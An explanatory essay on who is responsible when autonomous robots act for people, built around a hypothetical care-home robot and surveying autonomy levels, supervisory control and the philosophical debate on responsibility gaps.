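# Responsibility, deference and human oversight when autonomous robots act for people

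## What it means for a robot to act for someone

A cognitive robot perceives its surroundings, reasons about them, plans and acts, with little moment-to-moment direction from a person. People build such robots to act on someone's behalf, for example by carrying laundry, driving passengers, packing parts or helping a frail person out of a chair. The person or organisation a robot acts for is its principal. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have studied this arrangement, often using different terms.

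*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined public care home in 2036 where humanoid robots fetch water, change sheets and, when a resident asks, run a bath, "nice and toasty". We can extend the example to a resident who has lost much of the feeling in her legs. The nurses have forbidden any bath above 40 degrees unless a carer is in the room. She knows the rule and thinks it silly. One evening, with no carer nearby, she tells the robot to run a hot bath.

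If the robot complies and the water scalds her, someone will ask who is responsible: the resident who gave the order, the nurse on duty, the company that runs the home or the firm that made the robot. A second question is about deference, which means following a human's order or decision instead of the robot's own assessment. Should the robot have obeyed the resident or the nurses, and should it ever refuse them both? The third question is whether anyone was overseeing the robot. Perhaps a carer two floors up had a tablet with a stop button but also had six other rooms to look after. It is doubtful that this carer was supervising the robot in any useful sense. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, but it does constrain them, because it is hard to blame a person who had no real chance to stop the robot.

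### From sensing to acting

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as an actuated mechanism, programmable in two or more axes, that has a degree of autonomy and moves within its environment to perform intended tasks. Autonomy here means the ability to perform those tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum et al., 2025) points out that this definition excludes chatbots, which have no body, and 3D printers, which follow their instructions whatever happens around them. Autonomy in this sense is unrelated to moral autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself by reasons she accepts. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a good deal of autonomy in the ISO sense but no moral autonomy.

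In *Machine Ethics and Cognitive Robotics*, Narayanan (2023) defines cognitive robotics roughly as the study of how to give robots an architecture that lets them learn and reason well enough to do complex tasks unaided. Narayanan finds three basic stages in every approach so far: sensing and processing, decision-making, and reacting. Splitting decision-making into reasoning and planning gives the usual cycle of four. In the care home, microphones pick up the request and cameras locate the tub. The robot's software then has to work out what "hot" means and whether any rule applies. It plans a sequence (walk to the bathroom, fit the plug, open the tap, check the temperature) and sends commands to the motors. The sensors report the result, and the cycle starts again. Narayanan notes that the robot cannot decide on or react to what it does not sense. Similarly, a rule that never reached its software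 will not affect the plan.

Most robots at work today do little of this. Typical industrial robots follow completely defined scripts with minimal sensory input and no learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Robots that did learn used to need a separate control program, or policy, for each machine, task and environment. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys the models that have changed this. To build one, engineers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. The first such model, RT-2, appeared in 2023.

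The survey describes such a model as a policy π(A | o), where o is the observation and A is the robot's next several actions. The observation contains camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's readings of its own body. It doesn't include who gave the instruction. Unless the designers add that information, the model receives a nurse's instruction and a resident's in the same form and with the same authority. Most of these models also observe only the present moment, because long histories take a lot of computation to process and can lead a model to rely on misleading cues. If a nurse explained the bath rule at breakfast, another part of the system has to store it and give it to the model again in the evening.

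*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses separate models for planning and movement. A reasoning model talks with people, watches the room and works out the steps, while an action model moves the limbs. Together they handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. General-purpose models have since begun to do some of this work themselves. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) shows one directing a robot arm to set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it "zero-shot", without training examples of the task. The same model built a simulated copy of a pedal bin so that a four-legged robot could practise stepping on the pedal before trying the real one. Users can therefore give a robot tasks that its engineers did not foresee, which it may carry out with a sequence of movements they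 have not checked.

Success at these movements varies widely. Kadam and Parsa report that some proprietary models can clean unfamiliar homes, while some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Results for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which came out in November 2026, are also uneven. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, states among other results that the success rate rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), a humanoid running the model succeeded in 96% of pick-and-pack operations in a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz. Even 99% would be modest for a care home. Rachman and colleagues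 calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes.

Deployment is also uneven across types of robot. Rachman and colleagues estimate that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, and most robots now deployed are older-generation, single-purpose machines. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is near 82,000. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in big cities. Humanoids in care homes are still a forecast, but they may not be far off. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years.

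### What a principal hands over

Delegating a task means letting someone or something else decide how to do it. A resident who asks a robot for a bath lets it choose the method and judge some facts, such as whether the tub is full or the floor is wet. The robot's software also interprets whatever her instructions leave vague, such as whether "hot" means 39°C or 48°C. She still sets the goal and normally keeps the right to cancel the task. A nurse who sends the robot in her place delegates the same decisions but still has a duty to keep the resident safe.

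The home bought the robot and set it up, and the bath would be for the resident, so both have a claim to be the robot's principal. The resident has a strong say over her own comfort and body, while the home has a duty of care and must also consider the other residents. Many hard cases about obedience involve a robot serving two parties who want incompatible things.

When a robot carries out an order, it selects the actions that produce the effect. The person who gave the order did not choose those actions and often could not have predicted them. A hammer raises none of these problems because it only passes on the movement of the hand that holds it. If the blow lands on a thumb, the carpenter aimed badly or the head was loose.

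An employed human carer also selects actions, but she can understand why the bath rule exists and tell when it plainly does not fit. She can object to an order, and she can lose her job and feel guilt if she does wrong. If she scalds a resident, the family can be angry with someone who understands their anger. Nothing comparable is true of present robots, and Araiza-Illan and colleagues take it as generally clear that responsibility in robotics means the responsibility of humans.

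A solicitor who signs a contract for a client is the client's agent in law. In common-law systems, both the agent and the person they act for, called the principal, must consent to this relationship. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can commit the principal to obligations towards other people, within the authority the principal has granted. A robot has no legal personality, so it cannot consent or owe anything. It can therefore act on someone's behalf in the everyday sense without being anyone's agent in law.

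Taking a task back from a robot also differs from taking it back from a software assistant. Araiza-Illan and colleagues observe that ending an interaction with a robot is not as simple as uninstalling an app, and that a robot still affects the space around it after someone has turned it off. If a robot has lifted a resident halfway out of the tub, it has to finish the lift or lower her gently, and cutting the power may be the worst option.

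### Levels of autonomy

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine does by itself is a classification for driving, published in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for the car industry. It runs from level 0 to level 5. Narayanan, who found no comparable scheme for robots, adapted it and added two levels.

| Level | SAE: driving | Narayanan: robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | A human fully guides and controls the robot |
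| 1 | The car helps with steering or with speed | A human supports the robot in some functions |
| 2 | The car helps with both, and the driver keeps watching the road | The robot supports humans in specified situations |
| 3 | The system drives and watches the road, and the driver must be ready to take over | A human can hand over control and take it back when needed |
| 4 | The system drives even if the driver fails to answer a request to intervene | A human is present but does not control every situation |
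| 5 | The system completes the whole journey without a driver | The robot works with no human involvement |
| 6 | (none) | The robot has a moral sense of when to act alone, and hands control back in moral indecision |
| 7 | (none) | The robot decides what is right or wrong with no human intervention |

On this scheme cognitive robots begin at level 3. Levels 6 and 7 are proposals, and Narayanan leaves open whether anyone can build them.

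The scale ranks robots both by how much they do without people and by who makes the moral judgements, so autonomy doesn't rise steadily down the robot column. No human takes part at level 5, but a human is involved again at level 6. A level 6 robot therefore has less autonomy in the engineering sense than a level 5 robot, but a greater capacity to tell when a choice raises a moral problem.

Level 6 also depends on having enough time for a handover. Narayanan describes a self-driving vehicle that can no longer brake for a cyclist and whose only other option is to swerve into a mother and child on the pavement. It is too late to give the driver control. He argues that a vehicle that makes a reasoned, transparent choice deserves more trust than one that hands over when the driver can no longer react. The bath is an easier case because the robot can leave the tap shut while it calls a nurse.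 Even there, the robot hands over only if it detects that it is uncertain, so it will not call for help if it has misread the situation with high confidence. Developers have started to measure this ability. Parada describes a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests, among other things, whether a robot's reasoning model asks for human intervention when it is uncertain.

Another weakness of a single number is that it describes the whole machine, even though a robot's autonomy can vary between tasks. The care-home robot might walk the corridors alone, run baths only while a carer can take over, and lift people only under direct control. It might work out by itself that a resident has fallen but let a nurse decide whether to move her. The number also doesn't measure the stakes. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams a flat unattended ranks high but can do little damage.

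### Where the supervisor stands

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at the same relation from the human side. In what he called supervisory control, a person directs a machine that uses feedback to control its own actions. Instead of doing the task, the person has five functions: planning what the machine should do and within what limits, teaching it by programming or instructing it, monitoring it for failures while it runs, intervening when something goes wrong or the goal changes, and learning from what happened to improve the next plan. In the care home, these functions fall to different people. A manager plans, a technician teaches, and the carer with the tablet monitors and intervenes. The learning falls to whoever reads the incident reports, so it may not happen if no one reads them.

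A coarser vocabulary classifies supervisors by when they exercise control. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, like a carer who must press "approve" before the bath tap opens. A human on the loop watches and can step in, like a carer who sees the bathroom on a screen next to a stop button. A human over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and is absent when the robot acts, like a manager who fixed the bath's maximum temperature last month. A home could have all three at once.

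How strictly a person in the loop controls a robot depends greatly on what counts as one action. Nobody can approve hundreds of decisions in a few minutes, so the person has to approve larger tasks instead. A carer who approves "run the bath" has not approved a particular temperature. A carer on the loop may be too slow to intervene, because very hot water burns skin within seconds and the carer must notice, understand and react before then. Limits set from over the loop work at any speed, but only for dangers that someone thought of in advance. A stop button or an approval screen therefore falls short of what philosophers call meaningful human control, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons.

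### Kinds of responsibility

When people say after an accident that someone must be responsible, they can mean at least five things. The simplest is causal responsibility, as when a robot opens a tap and the water burns someone. Araiza-Illan and colleagues are willing to attribute causal responsibility directly to robots, but they reserve moral responsibility for humans. Role responsibility comes with a position and exists before anything goes wrong. A duty nurse, for example, is responsible for the residents on her floor even on a night when nothing happens.

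Culpability means being at fault for a harm and deserving blame for it. Answerability is the weaker demand that a person explain or justify what happened. The manager of the home owes the family an explanation of why a robot was running baths in the evening, even if every decision she made was sensible. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It often accompanies fault but does not require it. A court may order an employer to pay for an employee's carelessness even though the employer did nothing wrong. The home could thus be liable and the manager answerable while nobody is culpable, so an argument that confuses these terms will go wrong.

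Culpability is the hardest of the five to establish, because a person deserves blame only under certain conditions. The two standard conditions, control and knowledge, go back to Aristotle, who held that people do not act voluntarily when they act under force or in ignorance. Under the control condition, a person deserves blame only for what she had some power to do or prevent. If a bus brakes hard and a standing passenger falls onto a stranger's foot, the stranger has no good reason to blame him. But the passenger deserves some blame if he had let go of the rail to type a message, because he gave up the control he had a moment earlier.

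The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what might result. A host who serves peanut sauce to a guest who never mentioned her peanut allergy has caused an injury but is not to blame. A caterer who serves the same sauce without asking is more to blame, because asking about allergies is part of the job. Ignorance excuses a person only if she had no duty to find out, and how much she has to find out depends on her role.

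In the bath case, it is unclear whether anyone meets both conditions. The carer with the tablet had a stop button, but she was in another room and no alarm sounded, so she did not know anything was wrong. The engineers who trained the model knew in a general way that it sometimes misjudges instructions, but they had no control over the tap that evening. The resident gave the order and knew the rule, but she had so little feeling in her legs that she could not tell how hot the water was. The manager had the most control, since she could have kept the robot out of bathrooms. Whether she is to blame depends on what she could reasonably have learned about the robot's failures before she let it in. If she made every reasonable check, the case may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a harm for which someone seemingly should be responsible, but no one meets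 the conditions.

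## Whether autonomous robots leave no one responsible

Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with the ordinary view that the operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it departs from the specification. The operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator because it tells the operator what to expect. For a familiar object, the manual can be unwritten. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

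Machines that learn upset this arrangement, and Matthias's argument for why can be set out in six steps:

1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules of behaviour, in response to surroundings that its maker never saw.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent some of the particular things it does.
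4. So neither has enough control over those acts to be justly responsible for them.
5. Nobody else is responsible for them either.
6. When such an act causes harm, then, no one is responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, and so the gap will widen.

One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover. In the first version, a technician on Earth steers it by remote control. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody would blame the technician and that society would bear the cost. In the second version, the rover steers itself and learns. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge similar-looking ground. It also falls into a hole, but this time the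 technician gave no command that led there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

Matthias thinks better programming would not remove the problem. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a more careful programmer could not have prevented them all. He also rejects statistics as an answer. Even if a maker knew that 97% of its lifts ran within 1% of their best performance, it could not rule out an error by any particular lift.

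### Autonomous weapons

Matthias assumes that the machine itself is not responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers whether it could be, along with other possibilities. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or confused its orders. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

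The programmers are at fault only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever deployed it accepted that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

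Sparrow accepts that an officer who sends out a merely unpredictable weapon is responsible for that risk, just like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. But once a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, so punishing the officer means punishing him for a decision he did not make.

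The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which on Sparrow's account could be morally responsible only if it were a proper target of blame and therefore of punishment. A court could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. Its suffering would also have to matter morally, so that if the robot proved innocent, we would feel that we had wronged it and owed it something. When Sparrow wrote, no existing or planned machine came close to meeting that condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to die in battle would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to spare soldiers.

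Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that this is the least respect one owes an enemy, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Because he finds no one who can be responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, he concludes that deploying them would be unethical. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not fully understand the moral meaning of what they do.

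Sparrow's argument covers only machines that make decisions in a strong sense, and he accepts that the autonomous weapons of the time were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. On his condition about suffering, Lauwaert and Oimann agree in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* that there is no point in calling something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it. But they think the ability to suffer is not enough, since a dog feels pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. The philosopher Daniel Tigard suggests that artificial agents could bear the consequences of harmful behaviour without suffering as we do, by learning from their mistakes. Retraining a robot in this way might well make it safer, but few victims would regard it as punishment.

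### One accident and four gaps

Both arguments are about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats the lack of anyone to blame as one of four gaps, each with its own causes. A single accident can involve all four. Suppose a robot in a care home run by the local council walks residents to dinner and learns from each trip which way is quickest. After some months it starts cutting through the laundry corridor. One evening the floor there is wet, and a resident who uses a walking frame slips and breaks his hip.

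A culpability gap arises when everyone involved has a good excuse. In a care home, for example, the firm that built the robot did not choose the corridor it took. Another firm supplied the learning software, a third supplied data from other homes, and the carer on duty did not know the route had changed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such cases long before robots did, because many people each contributed a little to the result.

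Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish this "problem of many hands" from a true responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find no one responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, one person had left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had left out lights that might have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what.

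The injured resident may ask the carer why the robot took him that way. She cannot tell him, and perhaps the engineers can't either, because the robot's tendency to take the corridor is spread across the numerical weights of a neural network. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this lack of answerability between people a moral accountability gap.

Since the council runs the home, it also owes the public an explanation. If the council bought the robot from a company that keeps its software secret, councillors may not be able to find out who decided that speed mattered more than a dry floor. This public accountability gap can remain even if the company's engineers understand the robot perfectly.

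The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before the accident. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and to promote goals that society shares. The engineers may have thought that they were responsible for speed and the home was responsible for preventing falls, so they did not recognise a duty they had. The manager may have known that she ought to restrict the robot's routes but never learned how. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count both failing to recognise a duty and being unable to fulfil a known one as gaps in active responsibility.

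Closing one gap can leave another open. A readable record of the robot's route choices would help the carer answer the resident, but it would not make anyone culpable. A court might find the manufacturer culpable while the council still had no explanation to offer.

### The wish to punish

The resident's family may want more than an explanation and a payment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, but in many cases neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but there is no one it would be right to punish. Insurance funds, or rules that impose liability without fault, can ensure that victims are compensated, but Danaher thinks the retribution gap is much harder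 to fill.

His evidence comes from psychology and anthropology. Every known society punishes, and in experiments people punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off. Studies by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that people match punishments to how serious the wrong was and how blameworthy the wrongdoer was. These findings are about humans punishing humans, so applying them to robots is a prediction.

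Danaher also holds that retributive blame requires an intention to harm, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. So even if an engineer was careless about wet floors, the family might have no one who deserves retributive punishment. Large teams make the mismatch worse because many people share any blame, and each bears only a little.

People might blame the robot. In a 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people attributed less responsibility to robots that looked less human. Danaher objects that looks and explanations should be irrelevant to blame, and warns that manufacturers could exploit these habits by building robots that draw anger away from the company. This warning matters more as humanoid robots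 enter care homes, where a human shape also has ordinary uses.

A strict retributivist could reply that nothing has gone wrong here, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but thinks people's unmet wish to punish is still dangerous, because they may satisfy it by punishing a scapegoat. In the care home, the most likely scapegoat is probably the carer who was nearest.

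### Foreseeing a risk

Matthias argues that if no one could predict a particular act, no one had enough control over it to be responsible. This inference assumes a lot, as another of his examples shows. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999, could learn new movements. Matthias imagines an advanced version that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Sony could hardly have predicted the gallop, but it could have predicted that robots that keep changing how they move would sometimes collide with things, and that some would be used around children.

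Blame often requires only that a person could foresee a risk. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting a pedestrian even though he did not know whom he would hit or where. Likewise, the engineers of the care-home robot did not need to foresee that it would use the laundry corridor, only that a robot that picks its own routes for speed might some day pick a dangerous one. They could then have exercised control by keeping it to the main corridors.

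Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, makes the same point with the example of an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle after making no effort to anticipate or reduce its risks. The vehicle injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted with any precision. She is still to blame, because she failed to take reasonable care. Königs concludes that a gap is plausible only where the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. He challenges those who believe in gaps to describe cases in which people handle a robot carefully and its autonomy removes a responsibility they would otherwise have had.

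Matthias anticipates part of this in a footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly advertising its dangers. He calls that a different point, but it is not clear that it is different. If someone was at fault for releasing a machine because it might cause a certain kind of harm, and it then causes that kind of harm, we would normally blame that person for the harm too.

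Danaher argues that deploying an unpredictable machine is not always a fault, so a responsibility gap can still arise. We do not treat the makers of other useful devices as always at fault, and it would be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, note that a traveller who knows she might be mugged on holiday is not responsible for the mugging if she took sensible precautions. Matthias's own example of a program that detects lung cancer supports the same point. It is meant for poor rural areas without an experienced pathologist, and it errs towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. Some patients will get a frightening wrong diagnosis, yet releasing the program may well be right.

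Whether deployment is a fault therefore depends on how large the risk is, how useful the machine is and what precautions people took. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that developers of autonomous systems must think harder than other designers about possible harms because they often cannot predict what the systems will decide. A manager who let the robot roam after a week's trial would be culpable for the broken hip. But a manager who had tested it for months, closed off the risky corridors and checked its routes every week might not be, even if a resident slipped on a patch of floor that had been dry an hour earlier.

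Matthias's argument also depends on whether a robot keeps learning after it is sold. If the maker fixes the model before the sale, it can test the same model that its customers will use, and Matthias's second step does not apply. Such a robot may still do something no one expected when a user gives it a new task in an unfamiliar room, but makers of ordinary machines also face this uncertainty about the setting.

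The possible gap is now much smaller than Matthias supposed, although its size depends on what counts as reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare robots to bridges and buildings, which occasionally collapse even when everyone took proper precautions. They would tolerate failures for which nobody is culpable if designers keep the failure rate as low as technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what needs proof. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers were debating whether anyone can set comparable standards for a machine whose behaviour emerges from many people's contributions.

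### Arguments that there is no gap

Some philosophers deny that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They think every supposed example fails in one of two ways. Sometimes the harm was an accident and blame is not fitting. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, as a drunk is for damage he did after losing control, because he could have stopped drinking earlier. For a robot's harm, that person might be a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator.

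Other replies look for a human who is in charge when the robot acts. The philosopher Sven Nyholm treats a robot's actions as part of a joint activity with people, who supervise it and have authority over it. Johannes Himmelreich argues that being in command can give commanders control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, even though they do not direct each of its acts. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly answers Sparrow by arguing that the military hierarchy can settle who is responsible.

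These replies work best where supervision is close. A carer who tells the robot to take a resident to dinner controls whether he goes, but she has little control over the route if she does not know it has changed. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke add that spreading responsibility over a group can burden members who meant no harm and were not careless. Nyholm has since accepted that some gaps are real, arguing in a 2023 paper with Lang and a third author that opaque medical software creates responsibility gaps, which people should fill by voluntarily taking on some responsibility.

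Sebastian Köhler compares autonomous machines to trained dogs and other animals that people use as instruments. Owners have duties of care, and the remaining hard cases are accidents. Tigard argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to adapt to new technology. The history of lifts gives his view some support. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* notes that when automatic lifts replaced human operators, nobody complained of a responsibility gap, because accountability shifted to other people. Those lifts followed fixed instructions, however, while the lift in Matthias's paper learns from the traffic in the building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. This example shows that responsibility can shift when an operator disappears, but leaves open whether it can shift when the maker also cannot predict what the machine will do.

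### Whether a gap would matter

Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case in which no one is responsible for what an autonomous system does, because of the system's autonomy. He does not rule such gaps out, but he asks why anyone should worry about them. One worry is that people will take less care if they can escape blame. Königs replies that careless and malicious people remain blameworthy, so most of the incentive to be careful survives. The other worry is Sparrow's claim about just war, which Königs also rejects. He adds that someone may still have a moral duty to compensate the victim.

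Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that it is contradictory to accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. Loss and suffering are part of what "calamity" means, so a calamity that bothers no one makes no sense, though a hurricane far out at sea may bother no one. Champagne thinks that "responsibility gap" also means something bad, because being able to assign responsibility is good and being unable to is therefore bad.

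This shows at most that something of value is missing, not how much that matters or whether a robot's benefits outweigh it. Champagne's second argument concerns the engineer who took no care. He says that if a robot is truly autonomous, its maker has no say in what it does after release, so it is pointless to ask her to foresee and limit the harm. On his view, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built the robot.

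That is hard to believe of any robot that engineers can train. Champagne grants that training gives a robot tendencies, such as a lift's tendency to keep waiting times short, and a maker who can shape tendencies can make some harms rarer. He also says that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in his sense, so he and Königs may have different machines in mind. Königs's engineer is plainly to blame if her vehicle resembles today's robots, whereas Champagne's machine would be closer to a grown-up child.

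In a 2022 paper, Danaher went further than Königs and argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Many moral choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. If two residents fall at the same moment and only one carer is on duty, she may feel guilty about the one she doesn't help first. People cope with such choices by pretending they aren't tragic, by passing them to someone else or by bearing the burden themselves. Handing the choice to a machine could be a less harmful way of passing it on, because no other person has to feel guilty. But people would get this relief only if they accepted that nobody is responsible for the result.

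The relief is real, but it can be extended too far. Someone still decided how the robot ranks two people who need help and how many carers work at night. If nobody seems responsible for the robot's choice, the family may stop asking why only one carer was on duty. Danaher's argument is most convincing where no earlier decision could have prevented the dilemma.

### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that the problem with an autonomous machine is the risk it creates, whoever is to blame afterwards. They think the debate has mistaken this problem for a different one. In their later paper they call it a control gap, which exists when an agent has causal control over something but lacks the moral control that it ought to have or at least imitate. Causal control is the power to bring something about, and moral control is the ability to recognise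 moral reasons and act on them.

The care-home robot has a good deal of causal control over where a frail man walks. A human carer would see a wet floor as a reason to turn back. If the robot neither recognises that reason nor behaves as though it did, it has a control gap from its first day in the corridor, even if no one ever falls. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, by means that include safety engineering, social control and meaningful human control.

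Unlike a search for culprits, the proposal gives people something to do before an accident. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke doubt that it answers the original worry. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong, so a low overall risk does not turn a wrong into an accident. The comparison is somewhat weak, because an employee can understand what she is doing and be at fault, and a robot cannot. Even so, an acceptable level of risk would not give the man with the broken hip an explanation. Closing a control gap makes harm less likely, but the council would still have to account for the harm that remains.

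### Facts, concepts and acceptable risk

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Engineers can measure how well a maker predicts the kinds and rates of a robot's failures, even if it cannot predict each failure. Researchers could test whether companies take less care when they expect to escape blame, and whether victims stay angry after receiving compensation. Whether any robot makes decisions in Champagne's strong sense, or could suffer as Sparrow requires, is also partly a factual question, but people would first have to agree on what counts as evidence.

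Other disagreements are conceptual. Suppose that everyone took due care and the resident still fell. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that there is no gap, since blame is not fitting. On Königs's definition there could be a gap, but a harmless one. They may still agree about what happened and who deserves blame. Königs writes in a footnote that if a gap by definition required that someone ought to be responsible, his claim would simply be that gaps do not exist. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) concludes that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes to replace it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

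A conceptual dispute can still have practical consequences. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the debate to an older question about what role reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, should play in a theory of responsibility. Someone who thinks responsibility means being a fit target for resentment will look for a culprit and may find none. Someone who thinks it also includes owing an explanation will consider the council responsible even though no one did wrong.

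What counts as reasonable care depends partly on facts and partly on a moral judgement. Tests can measure how often a robot leads people across wet floors, but deciding how often is too often means judging how much danger a home may impose on its residents in return for the help they get. Until someone makes that judgement, nobody can say which of the robot's accidents were no one's fault.

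## Who could answer for what a robot does

Suppose the manager of the care home took every reasonable precaution, and the resident with the walking frame still slipped. Nobody was at fault, but he has a broken hip and wants someone to answer for it. The candidates include the manager, the robot's maker, everyone involved as a group and, on some views, the robot itself.

### Taking responsibility by choice

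The manager could volunteer to take responsibility. In 2015 Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something like this for autonomous weapons. A senior commander would accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the machines did, as a condition of holding the post. Victims would then always know whom to accuse. But blame requires fault. Accepting blame in advance cannot make a commander blameworthy if she did nothing wrong, and if she did, she would be blameworthy anyway.

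Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a milder version about answerability instead of blame. He thinks a suitably placed person can make herself answerable for harm a machine has done just by declaring that she is, much as people create obligations by making promises. Once the manager makes this declaration, she owes the injured man an explanation that would otherwise have been a kindness, and he can insist on it or let her off. Only people involved in developing or using the machine have this power, since an apology from a stranger would mean nothing to him.

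An obvious weakness is that the people with the most to explain have the strongest reason not to take responsibility. The home could make taking responsibility a condition of the manager's job, but the choice would then be much less free. Kiener also discusses a deeper objection, that nobody can create responsibility from nothing just by declaring it. He now replies that some responsibility existed beforehand.

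### Answering without being at fault

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from the law, where it means that no fault is required. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener holds that the driver owes the parents an acknowledgement, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, though the answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed".

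To explain how an obligation the driver fully met could still bind him, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason we fail to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who could not take her children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow. The driver's precautions were faultless, but their purpose was to keep people safe, and this time they failed. The next best thing he can do is answer to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but does not claim to have proved it.

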